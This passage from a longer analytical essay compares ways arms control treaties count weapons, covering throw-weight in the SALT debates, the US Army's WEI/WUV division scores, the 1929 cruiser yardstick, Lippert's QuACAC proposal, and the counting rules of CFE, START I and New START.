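Lowenthal gives the resulting totals as of 1982: 2,220,330 pounds of throw-weight for American ICBMs and 9,954,100 pounds for Soviet ones, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. Missile size accounted for most of this gap. The Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBM launchers by the end of 1979, or 1.3 times the 1,054 allowed to the United States. The average Soviet missile had a throw-weight of about 7,100 pounds, compared with 2,100 for the average American one, so the Soviet Union would still have led by 3.4 to 1 with equal numbers of launchers.

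James Schlesinger, the US secretary of defense from 1973 to 1975, became the main advocate of throw-weight inside the government. When Henry Kissinger, who ran American policy on SALT, suggested trading a Soviet lead in launchers for an American lead in MIRVs, Schlesinger answered that MIRVs were "a lot of crap". He argued that Poseidon's warheads were too small and inaccurate to destroy a silo, so large numbers of them did not offset Soviet missiles that could. In autumn 1974 he told the National Security Council that if Soviet warheads could land within a quarter of a nautical mile of their targets, an attack might leave only 100 Minuteman missiles.

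Pentagon officials thought the United States could still retaliate after such an attack. But Minuteman was the force they could aim quickly and precisely, and they worried that without it a president would have few ways to respond short of attacking cities.

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, extended the argument to SALT II in 1979. In a passage the Heritage Foundation quotes, he said the treaty limited the wrong things. Soviet launchers would fall from about 2,500 to 2,250 by the end of 1985, but the number of Soviet warheads would double from its level at the start of 1978, and the number of American warheads would grow by half. Nitze expected the Soviet ability to destroy hardened targets such as silos to increase tenfold, and the American ability fourfold.

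### What the defenders replied

Kissinger asked what difference it made if ICBMs were vulnerable when submarines and bombers would survive. A Soviet leader who destroyed every Minuteman would still face thousands of warheads at sea. Others doubted that the attack would work. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called a strike on Minuteman "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force, which owned the missiles, thought the danger was greatly exaggerated. But the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV, and their judgment rested partly on the poor accuracy of the SS-9.

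Jan Lodal, who led the National Security Council's working group on SALT, objected to throw-weight as a measure. It was one index among several, Lodal wrote in late 1974, and the United States led in accuracy, warheads and bombers. A formula in Firmage and Henry shows how much accuracy can matter. It rates a warhead's ability to destroy a hardened target as

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

where Y is the explosive yield and CEP is the radius of a circle around the target in which half the warheads would land. Doubling the yield multiplies K by 1.6, while halving the miss distance multiplies it by 4.

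Suppose yield rises in proportion to throw-weight and the Soviet Union uses its 4.5-to-1 advantage to carry as many warheads as the United States, each 4.5 times as powerful. The Soviet force is then 2.7 times as effective by this measure, and the United States can make up the difference if its warheads land 1.6 times as close to their targets. If the Soviet Union instead carries 4.5 times as many warheads of equal yield, American warheads have to land 2.1 times as close. Such leads in accuracy are plausible but hard to keep, and once Soviet guidance catches up, the throw-weight advantage regains its full effect.

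Pentagon officials had made a similar point in 1972, when they argued that accurate guidance would reduce the need for powerful warheads, and so eventually for high throw-weight. The critics were right that launcher counting hid a large difference between the two forces, but counting throw-weight instead would have left out differences in accuracy.

The United States had also chosen small missiles. Schlesinger told President Gerald Ford that the country had deployed many small warheads to show that it did not threaten Soviet silos. American officials would have welcomed a treaty that gave the United States credit for that restraint, but the Soviet Union had no obvious reason to make concessions in return.

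The Carter administration, which signed SALT II, compared the treaty with what might happen without it. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance estimated that the Soviet Union could have 3,000 missile launchers and bombers by 1985 without the treaty, 750 more than under it. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown added that the treaty allowed every new weapon the United States planned, including a larger ICBM, the MX. Both arguments depend on forecasts. Officials had used a similar forecast in 1972 to defend the Interim Agreement, saying that the Soviet Union might otherwise build 1,000 more ICBMs in five years. Van Cleave noted that the Pentagon's own earlier reports had expected Soviet silo construction to slow or stop.

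### From the Jackson amendment to SALT II

Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972 with an amendment by Jackson. In it, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union, but did not specify how to measure those levels.

American negotiators first sought equality in both numbers and size. Their instructions of November 1972 called for equal numbers of ICBMs and equal total throw-weight. In early 1974 officials developed a proposal for equal throw-weight on ICBMs with MIRVs. The versions that the Pentagon and the National Security Council preferred set the limit at 1.3 million pounds, exactly the throw-weight of the 550 Minuteman IIIs that the United States already planned to have. The Soviet Union rejected equal MIRVed throw-weight that summer.

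Throw-weight was also hard to define. According to NTI's *SALT II* (1979), a copy of the treaty with its agreed statements, the two sides eventually decided to include any decoys. They also had to distinguish a small rocket stage from a device that only releases warheads, and did so by whether the device could add more than 1,000 meters per second to the warheads' speed.

Firmage and Henry report that at the 1974 summit the Soviet Union wanted to limit warheads, of which the United States had more, while the United States wanted to limit launch vehicles, of which the Soviet Union had more.

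In October 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered a limit of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. The difference was to compensate for British and French submarines. Kissinger told Ford that 200 extra launchers would bring no meaningful military advantage, and that the United States planned to have only 1,976 in any case. He still advised Ford to insist on equal numbers because of the political reaction at home.

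Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal numbers at Vladivostok that November. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The Federation of American Scientists observed that the first figure was what the Soviet Union already had and the second was what the United States planned to build. The two leaders had set each limit at the larger of the two sides' numbers, so neither side had to give up much.

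Schlesinger accepted the equal totals agreed at Vladivostok, although the agreement did not limit throw-weight. The United States now had the right to build larger missiles if it wanted them. A few weeks earlier, Schlesinger had told the National Security Council that equal totals served the balance between the two arsenals, but that stability also required control over throw-weight and explosive yield.

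SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in June 1979, kept this structure. Article III limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from January 1981 (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). The treaty also set sublimits for missiles with MIRVs, discussed in a later section. The lower total would have required the Soviet Union to remove about 250 launchers and bombers and the United States none. Luttwak objected that the Soviet Union would give up only primitive missiles and worn-out bombers from the 1950s. Armies later gave up outdated tanks in the same way under the CFE Treaty.

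The Senate never voted on SALT II, but both governments pledged not to undercut it. As of 1984, both were keeping within its limits on MIRVs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Maintaining SALT II* (1984). The Soviet total of launchers and bombers stayed above 2,250 while the treaty awaited ratification.

### Did counting launchers cause the spread of MIRVs?

SALT capped launchers but not MIRVs, which created an incentive to deploy them. According to the Pentagon's history, this made the arms race worse. But the American MIRV program was already under way before SALT. The United States first flight-tested Poseidon in 1968, a year before the talks opened, and American warheads had already risen from about 4,000 to 6,000 by the time the Interim Agreement first limited launchers. Officials justified MIRVs as a way to get through Soviet missile defenses and cover more targets,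 and neither purpose depended on how a treaty counted launchers.

Later American deployments also suggest that the limit on launchers did not push the United States toward more MIRVs. If it had, the United States would probably have exceeded its original plans for its ICBMs. Lowenthal's table for 1982 shows 550 Minuteman IIIs, the number the Pentagon had planned in the early 1970s. Schlesinger did propose deploying more than 550 in August 1975, but he was responding to the possibility that SALT would fail.

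The Soviet case is less clear. The Soviet Union first successfully tested a MIRV in August 1973, 15 months after accepting a limit on launchers, so the limit could have influenced what it built. But it had begun developing its new missiles before it accepted the limit, and Jackson and Van Cleave both said in July 1972 that they expected Soviet MIRVs with or without SALT. Their testimony on this point is more convincing because they were hostile to the agreement and had reason to blame it for Soviet MIRVs.

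The limit had a clearer effect on the older Soviet missiles. Because the Soviet Union could not dig new silos, it had to remove an old ICBM for each new one. By 1984 it had removed all 308 of its SS-9s and about 510 of its 1,030 SS-11s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Without the limit, it could have kept many of these and put the new missiles in additional silos. Launcher counting therefore probably raised the number of warheads per Soviet launcher, but it may have kept the total number of Soviet warheads slightly lower than it would have been.

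A different counting unit might have stopped MIRVs only if both governments had wanted to stop them. Van Cleave recalled that in 1970 the United States offered a broad agreement that included limits on MIRVs, and that the Soviet Union showed no interest. In 1973 the United States proposed a freeze on ICBMs with MIRVs, when it had about 350 and the Soviet Union had none. When officials prepared further options that September, two of Kissinger's aides noted that every option let the United States finish its Minuteman and Poseidon programs. The Pentagon refused to give up any of its new weapons, and the Soviet Union would not accept a permanent American lead.

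## The case for weighting by capability

Limiting throw-weight was one attempt to limit what people feared about Soviet missiles. Supporters of capability weighting want every limit on equipment to work that way. They argue that a government worries about what its rival's weapons could do in a war, and that the number of weapons is a poor guide to that when some are much better than others.

Munitions are an extreme case. The biochemist Paul Doty, in *Implications for Conventional Forces*, estimated that a guided weapon is on average 20 times as efficient as an unguided one, and concluded that future counts would have to allow for this. If an army with 10,000 unguided shells replaces 1,000 of them with guided ones, an equal count is still 10,000, but by Doty's estimate the army now has the equivalent of 29,000 unguided shells.

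Equal counting also favors the side with better equipment. Three months after the CFE Treaty was signed, American M1A1 tanks fought Iraqi T-72s in the Gulf War. The M1A1 had thermal sights, better targeting and thicker armor. Lippert (2024), in *Military Balancing for Future Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, calls these differences decisive in that war and points out that a basic count treats the two tanks as equal.

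The advantage can grow as states modernize under their ceilings. In *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, a Congressional Budget Office study, Lussier (1988) compared two ways for the United States to strengthen NATO. It could spend about $48 billion over 20 years on modern tanks, helicopters and other weapons for its existing divisions, or about $41 billion on one additional division. Either choice would reduce the Warsaw Pact's advantage in ground forces by about 2%. If the United States had already reached a ceiling that counted every unit equally, it could buy the modern weapons but not add the division. A ceiling weighted by capability would treat the two options alike because their effect is the same.

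Weighting by capability would also have changed cascading. If an M60 counted as two older tanks, Spain would have had to scrap two of its older tanks for every M60 it accepted, and NATO's total capability would have fallen along with its number of tanks.

Weighting also gives rivals more room to bargain. They often want different weapons, for good reasons of geography or money. If they can agree on how many tanks an aircraft is worth, each can keep more of what it needs by giving up something else. Equal ceilings in every category don't allow this trade.

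All of this depends on somebody producing the weights.

### How the US Army scored a division

The US Army had been producing weights for its own planning, using a method it called WEI/WUV (weapon effectiveness indices and weighted unit values). Lussier (1990), in *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, explains the method and applies it to the treaty NATO was then negotiating.

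The first step is to compare each weapon with a reference weapon of the same class. For tanks, the reference was the American M60A1, with an index of 1.00. The M60A3, an upgrade with better fire control, got 1.11, and the M1A1, then the newest American tank, got 1.34. Army analysts based these indices on firepower, mobility and the ability to survive an attack.

The second step gives each class a value for its contribution to a unit's mission. For defensive operations in Europe, a tank of index 1.00 was worth 94 points and a rifle about 4. These values were subjective, and the analysts usually set them by pooling the judgments of military experts.

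The score of a division is then

S = Σₖ vₖ Σᵢ eᵢnᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of weapons of type i, eᵢ is the index of that type, and vₖ is the value of class k. The weight of a single weapon, wᵢ in the earlier formula, is its index times the value of its class. An M1 with an index of 1.31 is therefore worth 1.31 × 94 = 123 points.

Finally, analysts divided the score by 130,458, the score of a standard US armored division. The result is in armored division equivalents, or ADEs. Lussier gives this illustrative division, with rounding at each step:

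| Class | Weapons and their indices | Number × index | Class value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 150 M60A3 (1.11), 150 M1 (1.31) | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Antitank weapons | 150 TOW launchers (0.79), 240 Dragon launchers (0.69), 300 light rockets (0.20) | 344 | 73 | 25,112 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 Bradleys (1.00) | 228 | 71 | 16,188 |
| Armored personnel carriers | 500 M113s (1.00) | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
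| Small arms | 2,000 rifles (1.00), 295 machine guns (1.77) | 2,522 | 4 | 10,088 |
| Artillery | 72 155 mm howitzers (1.02), 12 8-inch howitzers (0.98), 9 rocket launchers (1.16) | 96 | 99 | 9,504 |
| Attack helicopters | 21 AH-1S (1.00), 18 AH-64 (1.77) | 53 | 109 | 5,777 |
| Mortars | 45 81 mm (0.97), 50 107 mm (1.00) | 94 | 55 | 5,170 |
| Air defense weapons | 24 Vulcan guns (1.00) | 24 | 56 | 1,344 |
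| Total | | | | 122,305 |

The division is worth 122,305 / 130,458 = 0.94 ADEs.

The division would score 0.89 ADEs with 300 M60A1s and 0.96 with 300 M1s. Replacing every tank with a much newer design would raise the division's score by about 8%, partly because tanks supply little more than a quarter of the score and partly because the Army rated an M1 at only 1.31 M60A1s.

That second number weakens the case for weighting. If it was right, counting an M1 and an M60A1 equally was wrong by less than a third, a smaller error than one might expect from the complaints about equal counting. The gap between an M1 and a tank from the 1940s would be larger. The index could also be too low, but it would then still be closer to the truth than a weight of 1.

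The class values are harder to defend than the indices. They make the 300 light antitank rockets, which soldiers carry by hand, worth as much as 47 M60A1 tanks. Lussier warns against using the scores to design a division, because the cheapest way to a high score would be to buy a single kind of weapon. Under a treaty, each government would instead be tempted to fill its allowance with weapons whose official weight was below their real value.

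A treaty could avoid much of this trouble by setting a separate ceiling for each class, as the CFE Treaty did. Negotiators would then need to compare tanks only with other tanks, and would not have to decide how many rifles equal a howitzer. But a state could no longer keep more of one class by giving up some of another.

### What the scores showed about NATO's proposal

NATO's 1990 proposal had the same ceilings for tanks and armored combat vehicles as the final treaty, but lower ones for artillery and combat aircraft (5,200 aircraft). By NATO's estimates, the proposal would have required the Warsaw Pact to give up 39,800 tanks and NATO 3,000. Lussier added up the scores of the forces each side could bring to a war after full mobilization. The ground figures cover central Europe, and the air figures cover the area from the Atlantic to the Urals. A ratio above 1 means the eastern side was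 ahead.

| Eastern capability divided by NATO capability | Before any reductions | Under NATO's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces, whole Warsaw Pact | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ground forces, Soviet Union alone | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Air forces, whole Warsaw Pact | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Air forces, Soviet Union alone | 1.0 | 0.6 |

On the ground, equal numbers would have produced roughly equal capability by the Army's own weighted measure. This is a fairly good result for equal counting, which ignores quality. Lussier expected NATO to be slightly ahead for most of the first 90 days because of its better weapons, its reinforcements from the United States and the time many Soviet divisions would need to get ready.

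Equal ceilings on aircraft would have left NATO ahead by about 1.4 to 1. Lussier measured aircraft with a different system, TASCFORM, which The Analytic Sciences Corporation had developed for the Pentagon. It starts with an aircraft's payload, range, maneuverability and speed relative to an F-4B fighter, and weights these according to the mission. It then adjusts for electronics, weapons, survivability and the number of flights the aircraft can make, and lowers the score for each year of the aircraft's age.

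Most of NATO's 1.4-to-1 lead in capability came from aircraft that the treaty would not have counted, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks that equal counting conceals differences in quality. More than 1,400 American aircraft based in the United States could have reached Europe within ten days of NATO's mobilization. With reinforcements, NATO would have had 31% more aircraft than the Pact and 40% more capability. Dividing 1.40 by 1.31 gives 1.07, so the average NATO aircraft scored only about 7% higher than the average Pact one. Weighting the aircraft in Europe would therefore have removed much less of NATO's advantage than counting those based in the United States.

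The difference in quality was larger before the cuts. The Pact then had 1.8 times as many aircraft in the region as NATO but only 1.6 times the capability, so the average NATO aircraft was about 12% more capable. The gap narrows because Lussier assumed that each country would retire its least capable aircraft first, which raises the average most for the side with more old aircraft. Outside central Europe, for example, the Soviet Union would give up all 410 of its Su-15 interceptors, a design from the 1960s, and keep all 255 of its new Su-27s.

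These figures describe a proposal. The final treaty's ceiling was higher than the number of aircraft NATO already had in the area, so NATO's lead under the treaty would probably have been smaller.

Lussier acknowledges that the scores are crude. The ground scores came from a 1979 Army study because later assessments used other methods or were secret. Both systems leave out training, supplies, communications, terrain, leadership and losses in battle. Leaving out training and supplies probably understated NATO's capability, since NATO spent more on them. The ground method also assumes that the hundredth tank adds as much as the first. Lussier therefore recommends the scores for tracing the effect of large changes in forces, and says they cannot predict who would win a war.

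They also could not show whether the Pact's lead was dangerous. Experts thought an attacker would need an advantage of between 1.2 and 2 to 1 across the whole region to be confident of success, and the Pact's was 1.6 to 1.

Assumptions about politics and timing also mattered more than how tanks were scored. In the 1988 study, Lussier ran the same method under three sets of assumptions. If NATO mobilized at once, France joined in, and Poland and Czechoslovakia stayed out, the Pact's advantage never exceeded 1.3 to 1. If NATO waited a week, France stayed out, and Poland and Czechoslovakia fought, the advantage passed 3.7 to 1 on the second day and never fell below 1.7 to 1 afterward.

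A supporter of weighting can answer that a treaty doesn't need to predict a war. Equal counting also leaves out morale and French politics, so the fair test is whether a weighted total is more accurate than an unweighted one. I think this is right, but the CBO's results suggest the gain in accuracy would have been modest for Europe's ground forces.

### Whether rivals' scores agree

A secret Soviet document suggests that the American and Soviet governments sometimes nearly agreed in private on how to weight weapons, although defenders of equal counting doubt that two hostile governments could ever agree. The document, which American intelligence had acquired by September 1977, rated both sides' weapons and divisions. Its system worked much like the American one, with the T-55 tank as its reference weapon at 1.0 and a Soviet motorized rifle division as its standard unit. The CIA's *NATO-Warsaw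 Pact Force Ratios in Central Europe* (1977) compares the results for divisions in the region.

| Method | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count of divisions | 56 | 25 | 2.24 |
| American scores | 35.64 | 18.58 | 1.92 |
| Soviet scores | 49.30 | 26.47 | 1.86 |

The two weighted ratios differ by about 3%, and both are well below the ratio from the plain count, mainly because American divisions were larger than Soviet ones. To come down to NATO's level, the Pact would have had to give up 55% of its divisions by the plain count, but 48% of its strength by the American scores or 46% by the Soviet scores. The two sides' analysts would therefore have roughly agreed on how much weighting reduced the cut.

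The American and Soviet scores agree less closely for individual divisions. American analysts rated a Soviet tank division at 0.64 of a US armored division. When the CIA converted the Soviet scores to the same scale, that division scored 0.85, a third higher. The totals still matched because the Soviet scores were also higher for NATO as a whole. They were no higher for American armored divisions and lower for American mechanized ones, so Soviet analysts must have rated the divisions of America's allies higher than American analysts did.

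Scoring errors that cancel out in a total can still distort a trade of particular units. If the United States offered to withdraw ten armored divisions in return for Soviet tank divisions of equal strength, it should get about 16 by the American scores but about 12 by the Soviet scores.

Neither side had produced its scores for bargaining, either. In talks on a weighted ceiling, American negotiators would have had good reason to hide that their analysts rated a Soviet tank division so low. The CIA comparison is good evidence that experts on both sides could find similar answers when they wanted accurate ones, but much weaker evidence of what their governments would have accepted in Vienna.

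There was less agreement about aircraft. GAO's *NATO-Warsaw Pact* (1988), a record of two expert workshops, describes a lecture in which a Polish specialist rated NATO aircraft five times as effective as Pact aircraft. Lussier's scores imply a difference of about 12%. The Polish figure included the quality of personnel and ground control, which TASCFORM left out, so the two estimates measure different things. Negotiators would first have had to choose what to measure. A fivefold weight would have let the Pact keep five aircraft for each of NATO's.

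Soviet planners also adjusted their estimates for things no treaty could list. According to one workshop participant, they reckoned that surprise and a good commander could each double a force's effectiveness, that a bad staff could halve it, and that the soldiers' nationality mattered.

### The cruiser yardstick of 1929

The United States had already tried to introduce a weighting formula in a negotiation over warships. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It held each new cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones, and Naval Arms Limitation* (Braisted, 1991) describes what followed.

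At the failed Geneva conference of 1927, the United States proposed that it and Britain each have at most 300,000 tons of cruisers. American admirals wanted large ships with 8-inch guns that could operate far from home. Britain needed many cruisers to patrol its shipping routes all over the world, but most of them could be smaller. It wanted at least 70, which Admiral Hilary Jones, an American delegate, calculated would total 600,000 tons.

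Both governments accepted parity in principle, but equal tonnage meant something different to each. In February 1929 Jones suggested a formula that would express the value of a light cruiser with 6-inch guns in terms of a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. Two months later the American ambassador Hugh Gibson presented the idea to a League of Nations commission in Geneva. The State Department proposed basing this "yardstick" on displacement, guns and age. It also wanted to let countries transfer some of their allowance between categories of ship at the agreed rates.

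The Americans then had to choose the numbers, and they disagreed. Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because crews could fire the smaller gun faster. He thought a cruiser at the end of its 20-year life kept 60% of its original value, while the General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised the Navy secretary, said 50%. If the gun and age factors multiply, 100,000 tons of 20-year-old light cruisers would count as 57,600 tons by Jones's figure for age and 48,000 by the Board's. The difference of 9,600 tons is almost the tonnage of one heavy cruiser.

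Jones's value for guns also reduced the count of a new light cruiser by only 4%, far too little to reconcile 300,000 tons with 600,000. Most of the adjustment would have had to come from the age of British ships or from Britain accepting fewer ships. The General Board remained skeptical of the idea and still considered plain tonnage within each category the most dependable measure.

Foreign governments showed little interest in the formula at first. Gibson was ready to explain the details in confidence to any country that asked, but Time reported that the Geneva commission adjourned without debating the formula and that neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see it. In remarks printed in the Thames Star's *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"* (1929), Charles Dawes, the new American ambassador in London, urged the drafters of any final agreement to write something the public could understand rather than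 show off their learning.

Even so, Braisted credits the yardstick with bringing the Americans and British back to negotiations and eventually to agreement. It gave both governments a respectable reason to accept unequal tonnage without giving up parity. By September 1929 they had the outline of a bargain. As The Spectator summed it up, Britain would have more total cruiser tonnage, and the United States would have more of the strongest cruisers.

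The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set its cruiser limits without the formula. Article 16, in the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, divides cruisers into two classes at a gun caliber of 6.1 inches and caps the tonnage of each class. It allows the United States 18 of the more heavily armed cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Within each class, every ton counts equally, whatever the ship's age. The negotiators had used the idea of weights to justify unequal limits, but they wrote those limits in units that anyone could check.

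Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general at the RAND Corporation, proposed something similar for nuclear forces in the 1980s. His "standard weapon station" was a common unit for missiles and bombers, under which a large missile would use more of a country's allowance than a small one. This would have resolved the main complaint about launcher counting in SALT, but the United States and the Soviet Union never adopted it.

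### QuACAC, a weighted limit for Europe

Lippert's 2024 article contains a recent attempt to design weights for a treaty from the start. He calls it the Quantitative Approach to Conventional Arms Control, or QuACAC. Its reference is a single infantry soldier, who is worth 1 point, and everything else gets a score relative to that soldier. An unarmed Humvee might be worth 5. A country's total is

T = E × (100 + Eₘ − Eₛ)/100 + P × (100 + Pₘ − Pₛ)/100

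E is the sum of the points for all equipment and P is the number of personnel. Eₘ and Pₘ are percentages added for strengths such as good maintenance or high morale, and Eₛ and Pₛ are percentages subtracted for weaknesses such as poor supply or training.

Suppose a country has 1,000 tanks worth 100 points each and 50,000 soldiers worth one point each. If its equipment deserves a net bonus of 10% and its personnel a net penalty of 5%, its total is 110,000 + 47,500 = 157,500 points. A rival who thinks the equipment deserves no bonus will get 147,500, so a disagreement over maintenance and supply changes the total by the value of 100 tanks.

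Lippert wants negotiators to use the scores to find trades. In his example, Russia accepts a limit of 1,500 tanks and 200 combat aircraft, while NATO accepts 700 tanks and 400 aircraft. If the two packages are worth the same and the two sides' equipment is equally good, one aircraft is worth four tanks. Lippert's method would also allow for NATO's aircraft being better, which would change the exchange rate and therefore the limits each side accepts.

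The scores would also help with vehicles that fit between two categories. A light tank would count for less than a heavy one, so the minimum tonnage that the CFE negotiators argued over would matter less. And when a country changed alliances, analysts could move its points to the other side. Lippert contrasts this with the CFE Treaty, which could not adjust to changes after it was signed. A new total would have shown the Soviet Union how far it had fallen behind NATO, though NATO would still have had to agree to any response.

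Lippert admits that the scoring is subjective. One analyst might give Russia's T-14 tank 105 points and another 125, and they would probably also disagree about morale, logistics and political unity. Somebody would have to list and score every relevant piece of equipment, and the parties could argue over what to include. The scores would need regular revision, since drones and modern targeting computers can greatly improve a 50-year-old gun.

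His solution is to give much of this work to a neutral international organization, which would monitor the balance and perhaps carry out inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. That might keep the two sides from skewing the scores in their own favor. It would also require Russia and NATO to let outsiders judge the quality of their armies and accept a lower limit on their forces if that judgment required it.

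## Middle courses between equal counting and full weighting

No arms treaty has used a scoring system as elaborate as Lippert's. Negotiators who saw that a plain count would mislead have usually kept it and added a rule to deal with its worst distortion. They have capped the strongest items separately, counted some items at a discount, allowed only one model, or given the two sides different totals. Governments find it easier to agree on such rules than on a full set of weights, but every such rule has left a gap that somebody could exploit.

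### Sublimits on the strongest items

The CFE Treaty let each group of states hold 30,000 armored combat vehicles. No more than 18,000 of these could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament combat vehicles, and no more than 1,500 could be heavy armament combat vehicles. A group at its ceiling therefore had to hold at least 12,000 armored personnel carriers. The treaty separates the classes mainly by their guns. A personnel carrier normally has a weapon of less than 20 millimeters, a fighting vehicle has a cannon of at least 20, and a heavy armament combat vehicle has a gun of at least 75 but does not meet the definition of a tank. The American commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists says the sublimits were meant to reduce the offensive potential of mechanized formations.

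The US Army's scores give a rough idea of how much this achieved. The Army gave a Bradley fighting vehicle 71 points and an M113 carrier 30. A group that filled its whole ceiling with Bradleys would have 2.13 million points. With 18,000 Bradleys and 12,000 M113s, it would have 1.64 million, or 23% less. To get this result, the negotiators only had to agree that fighting vehicles were the more dangerous class, without agreeing on a score for either vehicle.

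A sublimit does not constrain a party until the party reaches it, though, and NATO was far below its limit for fighting vehicles when it signed. Within each class, the treaty still counted every vehicle as one, from the oldest to the newest.

Other CFE sublimits dealt with readiness and location, which scores for individual weapons leave out. Of each group's 20,000 tanks, 3,500 had to be in designated storage sites, where an army would need time to get them ready. The treaty also divided its area into four nested zones. Each group could have 20,000 tanks in the whole area but only 15,300 outside the northern and southern flanks, and only 10,300 in active units in a smaller zone around central Europe. An active tank in Germany counted against four totals, and one in Spain against two. No single country could have more than 13,300 tanks. For a treaty against surprise attack, these distinctions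 probably mattered more than the difference between an M60 and an M1, and inspectors could check them with a map. The treaty set no zone limits for aircraft because they can fly from one zone to another in an hour.

SALT II set sublimits for missiles with MIRVs. The American Presidency Project's text of the treaty allows each side a combined total of 1,320 launchers for these missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, within the overall limit of 2,250. Of these 1,320, at most 1,200 can be missile launchers, and at most 820 can be launchers for land-based missiles, which created the strongest incentive to strike first.

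Suppose the Soviet Union had kept all 1,398 of its ICBM launchers, with ten warheads on each of its 308 SS-18s. If it had put six-warhead SS-19s in the other 1,090 launchers, it would have had 9,620 warheads on ICBMs. Under the sublimit, only 512 of those 1,090 could have held SS-19s, and the remaining 578 would have carried one warhead each, for a total of 6,730. The sublimit therefore lowers the maximum by 30% without changing the number of launchers.

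Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in a silo carried, so SALT II counted by type. If either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted against the sublimit, even if some held single-warhead versions. Lowenthal gives the American slogan for this rule, "Once MIRVed, all MIRVed". The rule made cheating harder, but loading fewer warheads did not lower a government's count.

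SALT II also limited how much each side could improve its missiles. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested, and each could introduce only one new type. Under the agreed statements in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), a change of more than 5% in a missile's length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight made it a new type. A change in guidance did not make it a new type, so the rule did not restrict the improvement that critics of launcher counting had most reason to fear.

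The restrictions on heavy missiles applied equally to both sides but had unequal effects. Neither side could build new fixed ICBM launchers or convert light ones into heavy ones. The Soviet Union therefore kept its 308 heavy launchers, while the United States still had none.

### Discounts for bombers and a cap on throw-weight

In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which limited warheads as well as launchers. According to the American government's commentary, FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a "warhead" in the treaty is a unit of account, not a physical object. Each missile or bomber counted as an agreed number of warheads, which could differ from the number it carried. The table compares START I with its successor, New START, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2010) and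 Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, describe it.

| Limit or rule, for each side | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
| Warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | No separate limit |
| Heavy ICBMs | 154 | No separate limit |
| Total throw-weight | 3,600 metric tons | No limit |
| A missile counts as | The number of warheads agreed for its type | The number of warheads it carries |
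| A bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counts as | 10 warheads (US) or 8 (Soviet) | 1 warhead |
| Any other nuclear bomber counts as | 1 warhead | 1 warhead |

An American bomber that counted as ten warheads under START I could carry up to 20 cruise missiles, and a Soviet one that counted as eight could carry up to 16. Pifer (2010), in *New START*, explains that American negotiators pushed for this discount because bombers are slower than missiles, can turn back, and have to get past air defenses, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. The negotiators wanted weapons on bombers to use up less of the warhead allowance than weapons on missiles, and were not trying to measure what 20 cruise missiles could destroy.

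The sublimit on missile warheads worked in the same direction. A side that wanted to use all 6,000 warheads could put only 4,900 on missiles, so the other 1,100 had to go on bombers. The United States could fill that share with 110 bombers carrying 2,200 cruise missiles, which would bring its true total to 7,100 warheads.

START I applied the discount only to the first 150 American cruise-missile bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones, which limited how far either side could exploit it. Each additional bomber counted as the full number of cruise missiles its type was equipped to carry. At most, 1,500 American cruise missiles and 1,440 Soviet ones could therefore escape the count, so the concessions were nearly equal even though the two sides had different rates and numbers of bombers.

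A government could test a new type of missile with a few warheads and later load it with more, so START I set a minimum number of warheads that each new type would count as carrying. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and 100-kilogram warheads counted as carrying at least four. Modern missiles use about half their throw-weight for warheads, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40% because some of its designs were less efficient.

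Fixed numbers can become inaccurate, as these did once the Cold War ended and both sides took warheads off their missiles. By Pifer's figures, in July 2009 the United States counted as having more than 5,900 warheads under START I but deployed about 2,200. Russia counted as having almost 3,900 and deployed 2,600 to 2,700.

START I's cap on throw-weight came closest to capability weighting. In 1991, American missiles had a total throw-weight of 2,361 metric tons and Soviet missiles 6,626, so the limit of 3,600 required a 46% cut from the Soviet Union and none from the United States. The Soviet Union could still keep about 50% more than the United States had. The cap was also hard to verify, so START I had to ban most encryption of the signals from test flights. New START, which had no such cap, let each side encrypt the signals from all but five tests a year.

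New START counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead, a rule Pifer calls somewhat arbitrary. Neither the United States nor Russia kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so there was no load to count. Hans Kristensen, a nuclear analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, reported that the United States had wanted to count the weapons assigned to bombers, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers. By Kristensen's estimate, the rule would have left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted in 2010. The 36 bombers at Russia's Engels base would count as 36 weapons, though the base might hold hundreds of them.

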